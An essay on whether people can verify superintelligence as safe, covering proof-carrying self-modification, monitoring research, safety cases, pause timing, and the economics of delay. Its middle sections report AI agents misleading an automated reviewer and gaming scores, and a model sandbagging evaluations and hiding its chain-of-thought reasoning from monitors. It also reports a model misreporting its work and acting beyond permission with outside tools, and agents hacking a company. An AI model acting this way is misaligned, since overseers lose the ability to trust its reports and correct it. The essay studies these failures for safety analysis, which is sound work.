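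The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after its next change. In his own example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer to every input, and the modification rule makes a program run for ever on every input except 0. Every program is therefore unsafe after the change, so an algorithm that always outputs "no" is right about every program known to be safe. The undecidable question in the example is whether a program was safe before the change.

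The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program counts as safe if it never gives a harmful answer to question 1, and each modification makes it treat question 1 as it used to treat question 2. Knowing that the present version is safe then doesn't show whether the next one is, and predicting the next version's answer can be as hard as the halting problem. So no algorithm can make this prediction for every program under every rule, but a developer who can choose the rule doesn't need an algorithm that general.

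### Changes that carry proofs

The developer could combine the Gödel machine's caution with proof-carrying code, and keep the part that checks proofs outside the system's control:

```
Program E:
    current = a first version, proved to meet the specification
    repeat for ever:
        run current until it proposes a new version and a proof
        if the checker accepts the proof:
            current = the new version
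```

The proof must show, in a fixed formal system T, that the new version will meet the specification for as long as it runs. If T's proofs are trustworthy and the checker works, every version is safe, because the first one is safe and each later one runs only after the checker has accepted a proof about it. No algorithm has to predict whether an arbitrary change is safe, because the system must supply a proof before it can make a change.

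Löb's theorem doesn't block this design. Each proof covers only one version, and the checker never changes, so no version has to prove that its successors' proofs will be trustworthy. People who trust T can conclude, by reasoning outside T, that the whole series is safe. Replacing the checker or T itself would bring the obstacle back, and people would have to decide whether to allow it.

Gumbau Mezquita's theorem doesn't rule it out either. The harmful case in his argument is a safe program that becomes unsafe, which never happens in program E. He concedes that his result doesn't apply to a system that may make only permitted changes, though he says this restriction sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. He is more doubtful about proof-carrying code, saying that stopping to check after each change keeps unchecked versions from running, but that the check itself has no general guarantee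 of being correct. This objection confuses checking a proof with deciding whether a program is safe, which no program can do for every program. A small program can reliably check whether each step of a given proof follows the rules.

The weak point is the condition "outside the system's control". Program E is safe only if the current version can't alter the checker, trick its operators into switching it off, or write a new program somewhere else and run it there. The specification has to forbid all of this, and proving that a version obeys requires a model of the hardware and the people around it. People can prove the software part, as they did for seL4, a kernel that keeps programs from interfering with one another whatever they do. Modelling the hardware and the people is the world-model problem again.

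Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a system must give up generality for people to certify its safety permanently. He says it must have stopped changing what it computes, and he calls such a system narrow. On that definition, a superintelligence with fixed code would be narrow even if it outperformed people at everything. Permanent certification also doesn't require a system to stop changing. A car's controller could work out the speed by a new method in every version and still provably keep to a speed limit, as long as the last step of each version enforces that limit.

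Program E will never adopt some safe versions because, by Gödel's theorem, they have no proof in T. It will also miss others whose proofs are too long to find. This loss is small if a computer can check the specification from the outputs, because a filter can then make almost any version provable. The loss could be very large for specifications that rule out the harms people fear most. Most improvements in AI now come from training, and nobody can prove that a newly trained network will do no harm in the world. If program E had to prove this about each new version today, it would reject almost every useful change and stay close to its first version.

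A company that ran program E would then fall behind competitors that didn't insist on proofs. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but calls it "uncompetitive" as a replacement for generally capable AI. This is a reason to expect that companies won't choose provable designs unless a law makes them, even if research makes the proofs much easier to find.

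## Is the science of checking AI catching up?

Until people can prove that a newly trained network is safe, developers have to rely on experiments, and many of their methods are only a few years old. People who think the verification gap can be closed expect these methods to mature. Developers can read every weight in a model, whereas no doctor can read every connection in a patient's brain. They can also copy the model, change one thing and run the same test on both copies as often as they like. And AI systems can now do some of the research themselves. On this view, people who call superintelligence unverifiable are repeating Comte's mistake, because the information needed to check a model is already in its weights and researchers only lack a way to interpret it. But AI models keep changing while researchers improve their methods, a problem astronomers didn't have with the stars.

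OpenAI holds a version of this view. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the limits could change as safeguards improve, and that the first would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Adjustable limits of this kind make sense only if safeguards can improve, but Altman and Brockman don't treat success as certain. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they warn that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding.

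A company that sells AI has a commercial reason to expect the gap to close, so its expectation is weak evidence. The results of the new methods are better evidence.

### AI agents that repair other models

Some of the most encouraging results come from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study involving Anthropic. Agents built on the company's model Claude Opus 4.8 did safety research, trying to reduce ten faults in small open models: agreeing with users' mistakes, giving in to jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in data, seeking power, deceiving people, making claims that a source doesn't support, showing social bias, violating privacy, exploiting loopholes in a task, and hiding uncertainty.

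Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, received its scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. The score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that the method closed. For example, a model that improved from 60% to 70% on a benchmark closed a quarter of the gap. A method got no credit unless it improved the model's performance on every benchmark.

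For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further tests still worked for training models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for fixing seven of the faults from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores, and the people couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it was. On three of the faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat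 this as a direct comparison. The costs are easier to compare, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a person.

For jailbreaks, the agents combined ordinary safety training with edits to a single direction in the space of a language model's internal numbers. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusing a request depends on this direction, which is much like the directions that represented chess concepts in AlphaZero. This shows that reading a model's internals can have practical uses. But a danger that nobody has thought of would be harder to find than refusal, which people can name and trigger whenever they like.

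A weaker model also improved a slightly stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 found training data that raised an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet chose the data by their effect on the same audit, so 65% may overstate the improvement. The two models were also close in general ability, scoring 156 and 158 on one index, whereas people would be much further behind a superintelligence.

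Reducing a fault doesn't show that it is gone. Chen and colleagues ran tests on sycophancy to see which parts of their setup mattered, and in those tests the unaltered setup closed only 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score. The agents also cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts. Mostly they resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the automated reviewer about what a method did. Monitors caught these attempts and the researchers excluded them, but Chen and colleagues warn that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

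They chose faults that existing benchmarks could measure. Much of the research needed for a superintelligence may not be measurable in this way. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues worry about research tasks that are vague and hard to supervise. If AI agents do these tasks, both they and the people reading their work may miss the same systematic errors. People would at least know if the research found no solution, but hidden errors could convince them that an unsafe system is safe.

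### Better behaved and harder to monitor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

Astra is also harder to monitor. Developers learn a lot from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Astra has more control over this text than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without the monitors detecting it, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

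This makes the number of flags harder to interpret, because a low number is weaker evidence of good behavior when the monitors have access to less. Suppose both models misbehave 100 times, and the monitors flag 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's. Astra then gets half as many flags without behaving better. There is no evidence that this happened. Astra evaded the monitors mainly when testers told it to, the monitors have access to its actions as well as its reasoning, and Astra also did better than Sol on other alignment tests.

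Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring "fragile". Developers' design choices can make it more fragile. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work without writing anything down. The experts quoted by Fortune feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read the reasoning at all, though they weren't necessarily worried about Astra's own reasoning. Developers could build models differently, so this part of the gap is contingent, but it can still widen.

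The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse on alignment tests, and OpenAI cancelled its release. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described two problems in a Wall Street Journal interview, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The tests revealed these problems before the public got the model, but the episode shows that a newer model isn't necessarily better aligned, even when its developer is trying to make it so.

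Other tests have missed problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff who used a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from what it had learned, and restored limited access. Most sciences improve by learning from failures in this way, but like the continual monitoring that Großmann recommends, this approach doesn't help much with irreversible harm.

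Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* cites an Axios report that some unreleased models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning or giving misleading explanations. If this is true, the problem extends beyond tests in which people ask models to be evasive. The claim is uncertain because Axios relied on unnamed sources.

### What developers claim in a safety case

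OpenAI doesn't claim to have verified that Astra is safe. In its overview, it rates the model's cybersecurity abilities as Critical, which means that with the right tools Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company added protections because of these abilities. Most of the evidence about Astra's behaviour compares it with its predecessor, Sol, and a model can be much safer than its predecessor but still far too dangerous.

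Developers in other industries go further and write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and calls the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI "nascent".

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" for these documents and says it is hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the guidelines, which cover training but not deployment.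 Developers should track whether models recognise tests, keep records that nobody can alter, and use live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The programs that score a model shouldn't see its chain of thought, because otherwise training might reward the model for hiding things there.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had begun to use safety cases by November. The company says it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it isolates models during research and monitors them. After its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, it also concluded that isolation alone isn't enough. These measures are meant to limit the harm a current model could do if misaligned, but they don't show that the model is aligned, and they become less reassuring if later models are better at escaping.

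The easiest safety case is that a model can't cause a catastrophe, but that case fails once the model can. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that it was "not yet obvious" how to rule out certain threats from AIs with sophisticated strategic abilities. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) says that nobody knows "even in theory" how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Westover expects companies to produce complicated cases that auditors approve under pressure, allowing dangerous work to continue. Both statements are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest little progress on the hardest part of the problem.

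Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, argues that applying established safety engineering methods to advanced AI quickly raises unsolved scientific questions. Engineers usually draw a boundary around the system, specify its operating conditions, and concentrate on its intended use. A superintelligence could cause trouble at each step, since it might copy itself across the boundary, people would want to use it under almost any conditions, and it might itself be an adversary.

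### Does anyone understand the argument?

A team used to have to understand its system to write a good safety case. AI can now write documents that look just as coherent even when nobody understands them. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose assessing the team's understanding separately.

Whoever decides whether to deploy a system would have to show that they understand the system and its surroundings, the argument for its safety, the decision, and why they are choosing it over the alternatives. They would have to explain the safety argument, predict how it would change if some evidence turned out to be weaker, and find plausible objections. The proposed tests include defending the safety case without help from an AI and dealing with an automatically generated argument that sounds plausible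 but contains a logical flaw.

The decision-maker would also list what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. A manager doesn't need to know how an evaluation works if only the result matters. If the decision depends on something they don't understand, they must learn it, give good reasons for trusting someone who knows it, or treat the gap as a reason not to decide.

This wouldn't rule out relying on the Riemann proof, since mathematicians have good reasons to trust the programs that checked it. For a superintelligence, the list might contain many gaps that the decision depends on, and there might be no expert to trust about them. The method would then count against building it. Barrett and colleagues have tried the method on two scenarios but haven't yet given the tests to decision-makers, so nobody knows how well the tests detect shallow understanding.

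### How would people know that the gap was closing?

Better scores on existing benchmarks could mean only that developers have learned to do well on those benchmarks. Correctly predicting how the next model will fail would be more convincing evidence of progress. Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI to forecast one generation's failures from information about earlier ones. Researchers could publish such a forecast before anyone trained the model. If it listed 20 kinds of failure, and the model showed 15 of them and ten others, the researchers would have foreseen 60% of its failures. They would also need to check how serious the other ten were, because even one could be catastrophic. The record so far is mixed. The 2025 warning about monitoring proved right, but it was general and didn't forecast how a particular model would fail, and OpenAI's evaluations missed new failures in its long-running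 model.

People can test the checkers by planting flaws. One team hides flaws in some models and leaves others clean, and a second team has to say which are which without hints. Including clean models makes it possible to spot auditors who reject everything. If the auditors found all of 300 planted flaws, the 3/n rule used for clean tests would put their miss rate below about 1% for flaws of that kind. OpenAI did something similar when it told Astra to evade its monitors, and some of the misbehaviour went undetected. Even a perfect score would leave open whether a superintelligence could hide flaws better than the people who planted these. A developer could already do so with the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described.

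The methods also have to keep working as models become more capable. The training methods that Chen and colleagues tested kept working over a modest range of model sizes, but monitoring the chain of thought became less reliable between Sol and Astra. A superintelligence would be outside any range that people have tested, so a trend from weaker models could support trusting it only if there was also a good reason to expect the trend to continue. A proof based on the system's design could provide that reason.

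## When does a temporary gap count as much as a permanent one?

Better ways of checking AI help with a decision only if people have them before they make it. Suppose somebody picks an unfamiliar mushroom and plans to eat it tonight. A laboratory that needs a week to tell whether it is poisonous is no more use for tonight's dinner than one that could never tell. Similarly, a verification gap that research could close counts as much as a permanent one for a particular decision if it will close only after somebody takes an irreversible step.

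The two cases still call for different actions. It makes sense to put the mushroom in the fridge if the laboratory can answer in a week, but keeping it would achieve nothing if no laboratory ever could.

With superintelligence, the gap would close too late if somebody could build one before people could verify that it was safe. This could happen if verification improves more slowly than capability, or if the necessary evidence can come only from the dangerous system itself. It could also happen if verification research needs help from an AI that nobody can yet trust, or if competition determines when a superintelligence is built, whether or not anyone is ready.

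### A race between building and checking

Nobody has measured how fast verification improves, or even agreed on a unit for it, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the best AI today is 8 times as capable as the best AI that people could verify. Capability doubles every c months, and the level that people can verify doubles every v months. After t months, the ratio between the two is

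8 × 2^(t/c − t/v).

The gap closes when this ratio falls to 1. The table assumes that capability doubles every four months unless somebody halts it.

| Case | Ratio after 12 months | Ratio after 24 months | When the gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification doubles every 8 months | 23 | 64 | Never, because the ratio doubles every 8 months |
| Verification doubles every 3 months | 4 | 2 | After 36 months, when capability has grown 512-fold |
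| Capability stands still, verification doubles every 8 months | 2.8 | 1 | After 24 months |

Suppose a superintelligence is 64 times as capable as today's best AI, and developers reach it in 24 months, after six doublings. Verifiers start at an eighth of today's level, so they need nine doublings. If verification doubles every three months, that takes 27 months, and the verifiers are three months late even though the gap was shrinking. If it doubles every eight months, that takes 72 months, and they are four years late. Delaying the superintelligence by three months in the first case or four years in the second would solve the problem, but no delay would be long enough if verification were impossible in principle.

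A single halt might not be enough either. In the last row, the gap closes after 24 months, but only for an AI as capable as today's. If developers then went back to doubling capability every four months, the ratio would be 8 again two years later. To keep the gap closed, they would have to advance no faster than the verifiers. At that pace, they would reach superintelligence 48 months after the halt ended, or 72 months from now, which is the same date as before because the pace of verification determines it.

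The four-month doubling time is also an assumption, since capability has no agreed unit. Computing power is easier to measure. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of slowing AI down, cites an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If capability also doubled every six months, the faster verifiers would close the gap in 18 months instead of 36. The slower ones would still fall behind, and the ratio would double every two years.

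AI progress may also speed up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation. If the doubling time for AI capability keeps shrinking and the doubling time for verification doesn't, verification will eventually fall behind, however fast it is improving now.

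### Evidence that only the dangerous system could provide

Safety research may go fastest once a superintelligent system exists. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that until then researchers can study only weaker precursors, without knowing which algorithms will matter. Afterwards they can run the actual system under restrictions, look for ways it fails, and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom supposes that progress would be very rapid for weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and then slower. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and pause briefly before deploying it.

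Whether this is good advice depends on which step is irreversible. In Bostrom's account, the risk of catastrophe comes at launch, so researchers can study the finished system first. But if a superintelligence could escape or manipulate its testers during that study, running it in the laboratory would already be the irreversible step, and the burst of progress would come too late.

Gan counts the danger of operating a model as well as the danger of moving to a stronger one. His scenario takes its main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. It begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends 18 months later with one that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If development proceeds at full speed, the chance of catastrophe along the way is 75%. The danger rises from about 0.5% a month at the start to a level at which a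 full month would carry a 70% risk.

In this scenario, an early pause reduces the total risk. A pause that starts after month 16.7 increases it, even if researchers get all the computing power it frees, because people would spend the pause running a model that was already dangerous, and new knowledge could prevent little of the remaining danger.

Gan also tries assumptions closer to Bostrom's. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what people learn at the start is no longer useful by then, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves from the start to month 9.2. The later pause lowers the risk of catastrophe only slightly, from 30% to 27%. All these figures are judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that if operating the system is itself dangerous, the pause should begin well before the point at which Bostrom would pause.

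Companies deciding whether to adopt AI face a milder version of this problem. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) points out that a firm that waits learns nothing about how AI would work in its own organisation, so a limited trial can be better than waiting or committing. This works because the firm can afford a failed trial. Weaker models can serve as trials for a superintelligence, but only for dangers that already appear in them.

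### Help from an AI that nobody can trust yet

AI companies hope that AI will speed up safety research enough to close the gap in time. But people would need to know the AI wasn't misleading them before they relied on its research, and that research was supposed to produce a way to check this.

People can avoid this circularity if they can check the work without trusting whoever did it, as they did with the Riemann proof. Much safety research can't be checked that way. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI would mislead people about its safety research if it could, and a 20% chance that reviewers would miss the deception. People would then have a 2% chance of relying on a false assurance. If relying on it led to a catastrophe, the risk would be twenty times the 0.1% that the comparison with nuclear power suggested.

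People could also use an AI that is too weak to be dangerous to do the missing research. Let h be the capability this research requires, and d the capability at which an untrusted AI could cause a catastrophe. If h is lower than d, people can get the help they need from an AI that couldn't cause a catastrophe. If h is higher, people would have to run a dangerous AI to learn how to make it safe. The gap would then be temporary in the sense that some AI could find a solution, but people would have no safe way to get the solution from that AI. Breaking the research into smaller tasks lowers h, and better containment raises d. Nobody currently knows whether h or d is lower.

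An AI that can do safety research can probably do capability research too. If it made both twice as fast, capability in the illustration would double every two months and verification every four. The ratio of capability to verification would then double every four months instead of every eight, so the gap would grow faster. The AI would slow the gap's growth only if it sped up verification much more than capability, or if people used it for verification alone.

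Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's view that people are not "just a year or two away" from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. This view already allows for the companies' plans to use AI in safety research, though Lifland calls those plans nebulous. Both this view and the companies' optimism are judgements.

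### When a competitor sets the date

A developer who is willing to wait may still lose the chance if a rival builds first. Roussel and colleagues, whose co-authors include Aguirre, model this as a game between two states that each choose to race or to pause. Four outcomes are possible:

- If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause.
- If both fear losing the race more than they fear a catastrophe, both race. This is most likely when they are almost level.
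- In between, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.
- The leader may also pause while the state behind, seeing a chance to overtake, continues.

The date set by competition depends partly on what governments believe about the danger, and they can change their minds or reach an agreement. But if they do neither, a gap that would take four years to close is effectively permanent for a state whose rival is one year behind.

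Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and thinks its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In the illustration, a year is more than enough time for verifiers who are three months late, but far too little for those who are four years late.

Gan asks when a regulator could keep the risk of catastrophe below about 5% a month without delaying development by more than a year. In his scenario, the answer depends on how productive safety research is, which he notes nobody has measured. At the productivity he assumes, the final model would need at least 17.2 months of safety research, even with all computing power devoted to it. The 18 months of development plus a year of delay would allow 30 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy could meet both limits.

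Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Amodei disagrees, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise covers a permanent gap but not a temporary one, where safe AI is possible but people won't learn how to build it in time.

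For that case, Amodei proposes slowing down, for example by having companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept to it throughout. These estimates are very uncertain, but delays this short could close the gap only if it was already almost closed.

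### What is waiting worth?

Economists have studied when to postpone an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea of quasi-option value, the value of what people can learn by waiting before they commit. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that people could clear for farming. They know fairly well what the crops would be worth, but not what the forest is worth, since it might contain valuable genetic information. They can't get the forest back once they clear it, but if they wait, they can find out more and still clear it later.

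The same reasoning applies to superintelligence. Suppose a safe one would bring a gain of 100, an unsafe one a loss of 1,000, and the chance that it is unsafe is 5%. Building it now is worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45.

If people wait for a perfect check and build only if the system passes, they avoid the loss, and the expected value is 0.95 × 100 = 95. That is 50 more than the expected value of building now, before any discount for the delay. With an imperfect check that approves every safe system and catches 90% of unsafe ones, the expected value of waiting is still 90.

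If nobody will ever be able to check that a superintelligent AI is safe, waiting doesn't help, and the choice is between building it now and never building it. The OECD chapter says there is "nothing to be gained by delay" when nobody can resolve the ignorance.

| Chance of disaster | Build now | Never build | Wait for a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 0 | 95 |
| 10% | −10 | 0 | 90 |

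With these stakes, whether the gap is permanent or temporary can change the decision. At a 5% risk, someone who thinks the gap is permanent should build now, while someone who thinks it is temporary should wait, so a permanent gap doesn't always strengthen the case for prohibition. At a 10% risk, both should refuse to build today, and they disagree only about whether anyone should ever build. The dividing line is a risk of 1 in 11, or about 9%.

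If people value a benefit 3% less for each year they have to wait, then at a 5% risk, waiting for the perfect check is better than building now only if the check arrives within about 25 years. Waiting can be worthwhile even if the check might never arrive. Suppose it will arrive either in ten years or never, and people will build anyway if it hasn't arrived by then. Waiting the ten years is worthwhile if the chance of getting the check is at least 31%. At a 10% risk, building now is worse than never building, so any chance of getting the check is enough to justify waiting, as long as people don't build without it.

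*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates the value of learning from the net value of waiting. If the check is certain to come in ten years and the risk is 5%, the information is worth about 37 in today's terms. But waiting also postpones a project already worth 45, which loses about 11, so the net value of waiting is about 26. Quoting only the value of the information therefore overstates the case for a halt.

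Waiting can do irreversible harm too. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and that a superintelligence might prevent many of these deaths. In his simplest model, people choose between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. They can expect to live another 40 years on average without one, or 1,400 years with a safe one. Launching therefore increases life expectancy as long as the risk that the superintelligence kills everyone is below about 97%.

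That figure is so high because he counts only people who are already alive. A catastrophe would take 40 years from each of them, while success would add 1,360. In the formula p < 1/(1 + C), C is then only about 0.03, meaning a catastrophe is 3% as bad as success is good. Also counting future generations would make C much larger. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that a far lower risk, of a few percent, could be a rational gamble for humanity. It also warns that even riskier gambles would be rational for selfish people who value their own survival, which is a reason not to let developers alone decide how long to wait.

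Even on Bostrom's terms, the choice changes if safety can improve. He then usually recommends launching at once or waiting a few years at most. If safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough. If it improves very slowly, waiting achieves little, and it is better to launch early or, when the risk is extreme, never. The longest waits are best when progress is slow but still fast enough to be worth waiting for. The Statement on Superintelligence, which sets a condition for lifting its ban, also makes most sense if people expect to learn something while they wait.

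### Would a halt slow down the research too?

The value of waiting depends on people continuing to learn, and a halt might prevent that. Research on checking AI uses the newest models, and much of the money and computing power for it comes from companies that sell AI. If a halt took these away, verification might stop improving too, and the gap would stay open for as long as the halt lasted.

Amodei thinks this would have been a good objection to the pause some people proposed in 2023. The models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way, and he compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If he is right, researchers could learn a great deal without more capable models. But people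 may later decide that today's models were also too limited to teach researchers much about alignment risks.

A halt could be worthwhile even if it slowed verification down. In the illustration, if verification doubled every 16 months instead of every 8, the gap would close in 48 months instead of 24, but without the halt it would never close. The objection is stronger if verification was already improving faster than capability. If it was doubling every three months, the gap would have closed in 36 months without a halt, so closing it in 48 would be a year's delay. Even then, nobody would build a superintelligence during the halt, but without one somebody might do so before the 36 months were over.

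The effect of a pause also depends heavily on how people use the computing power it frees. Gan assumes that if all of it goes to serving customers, safety research continues at half its usual speed, since companies still learn something from the models in use. If the freed computing power goes to safety research instead, people learn 2.16 times as fast as usual. In his scenario, starting with a 12-month pause devoted to safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. By the same formula, a pause in which all the computing power went to customers would reduce the risk to about 57%. If safety research achieved nothing, a pause would increase the risk, because people would spend longer running models that might be dangerous.

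These results can't show that pauses work, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk to about 40%, the level the AI Futures Project judged that a system of independent safety assessments could achieve. The comparison between the two pauses is more useful, because it shows how much less a pause could reduce the risk if it also stopped safety research. A law could avoid this by limiting the training of more capable models while allowing researchers to use and study existing ones.

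That reply fails if people can't learn what they need to know from existing models. A complete halt would then leave the gap open. People could close it only by building slightly more capable systems, one at a time, and learning to verify each before building the next. This would be safe only if a system slightly too capable for people to verify was still too weak to do irreversible harm.
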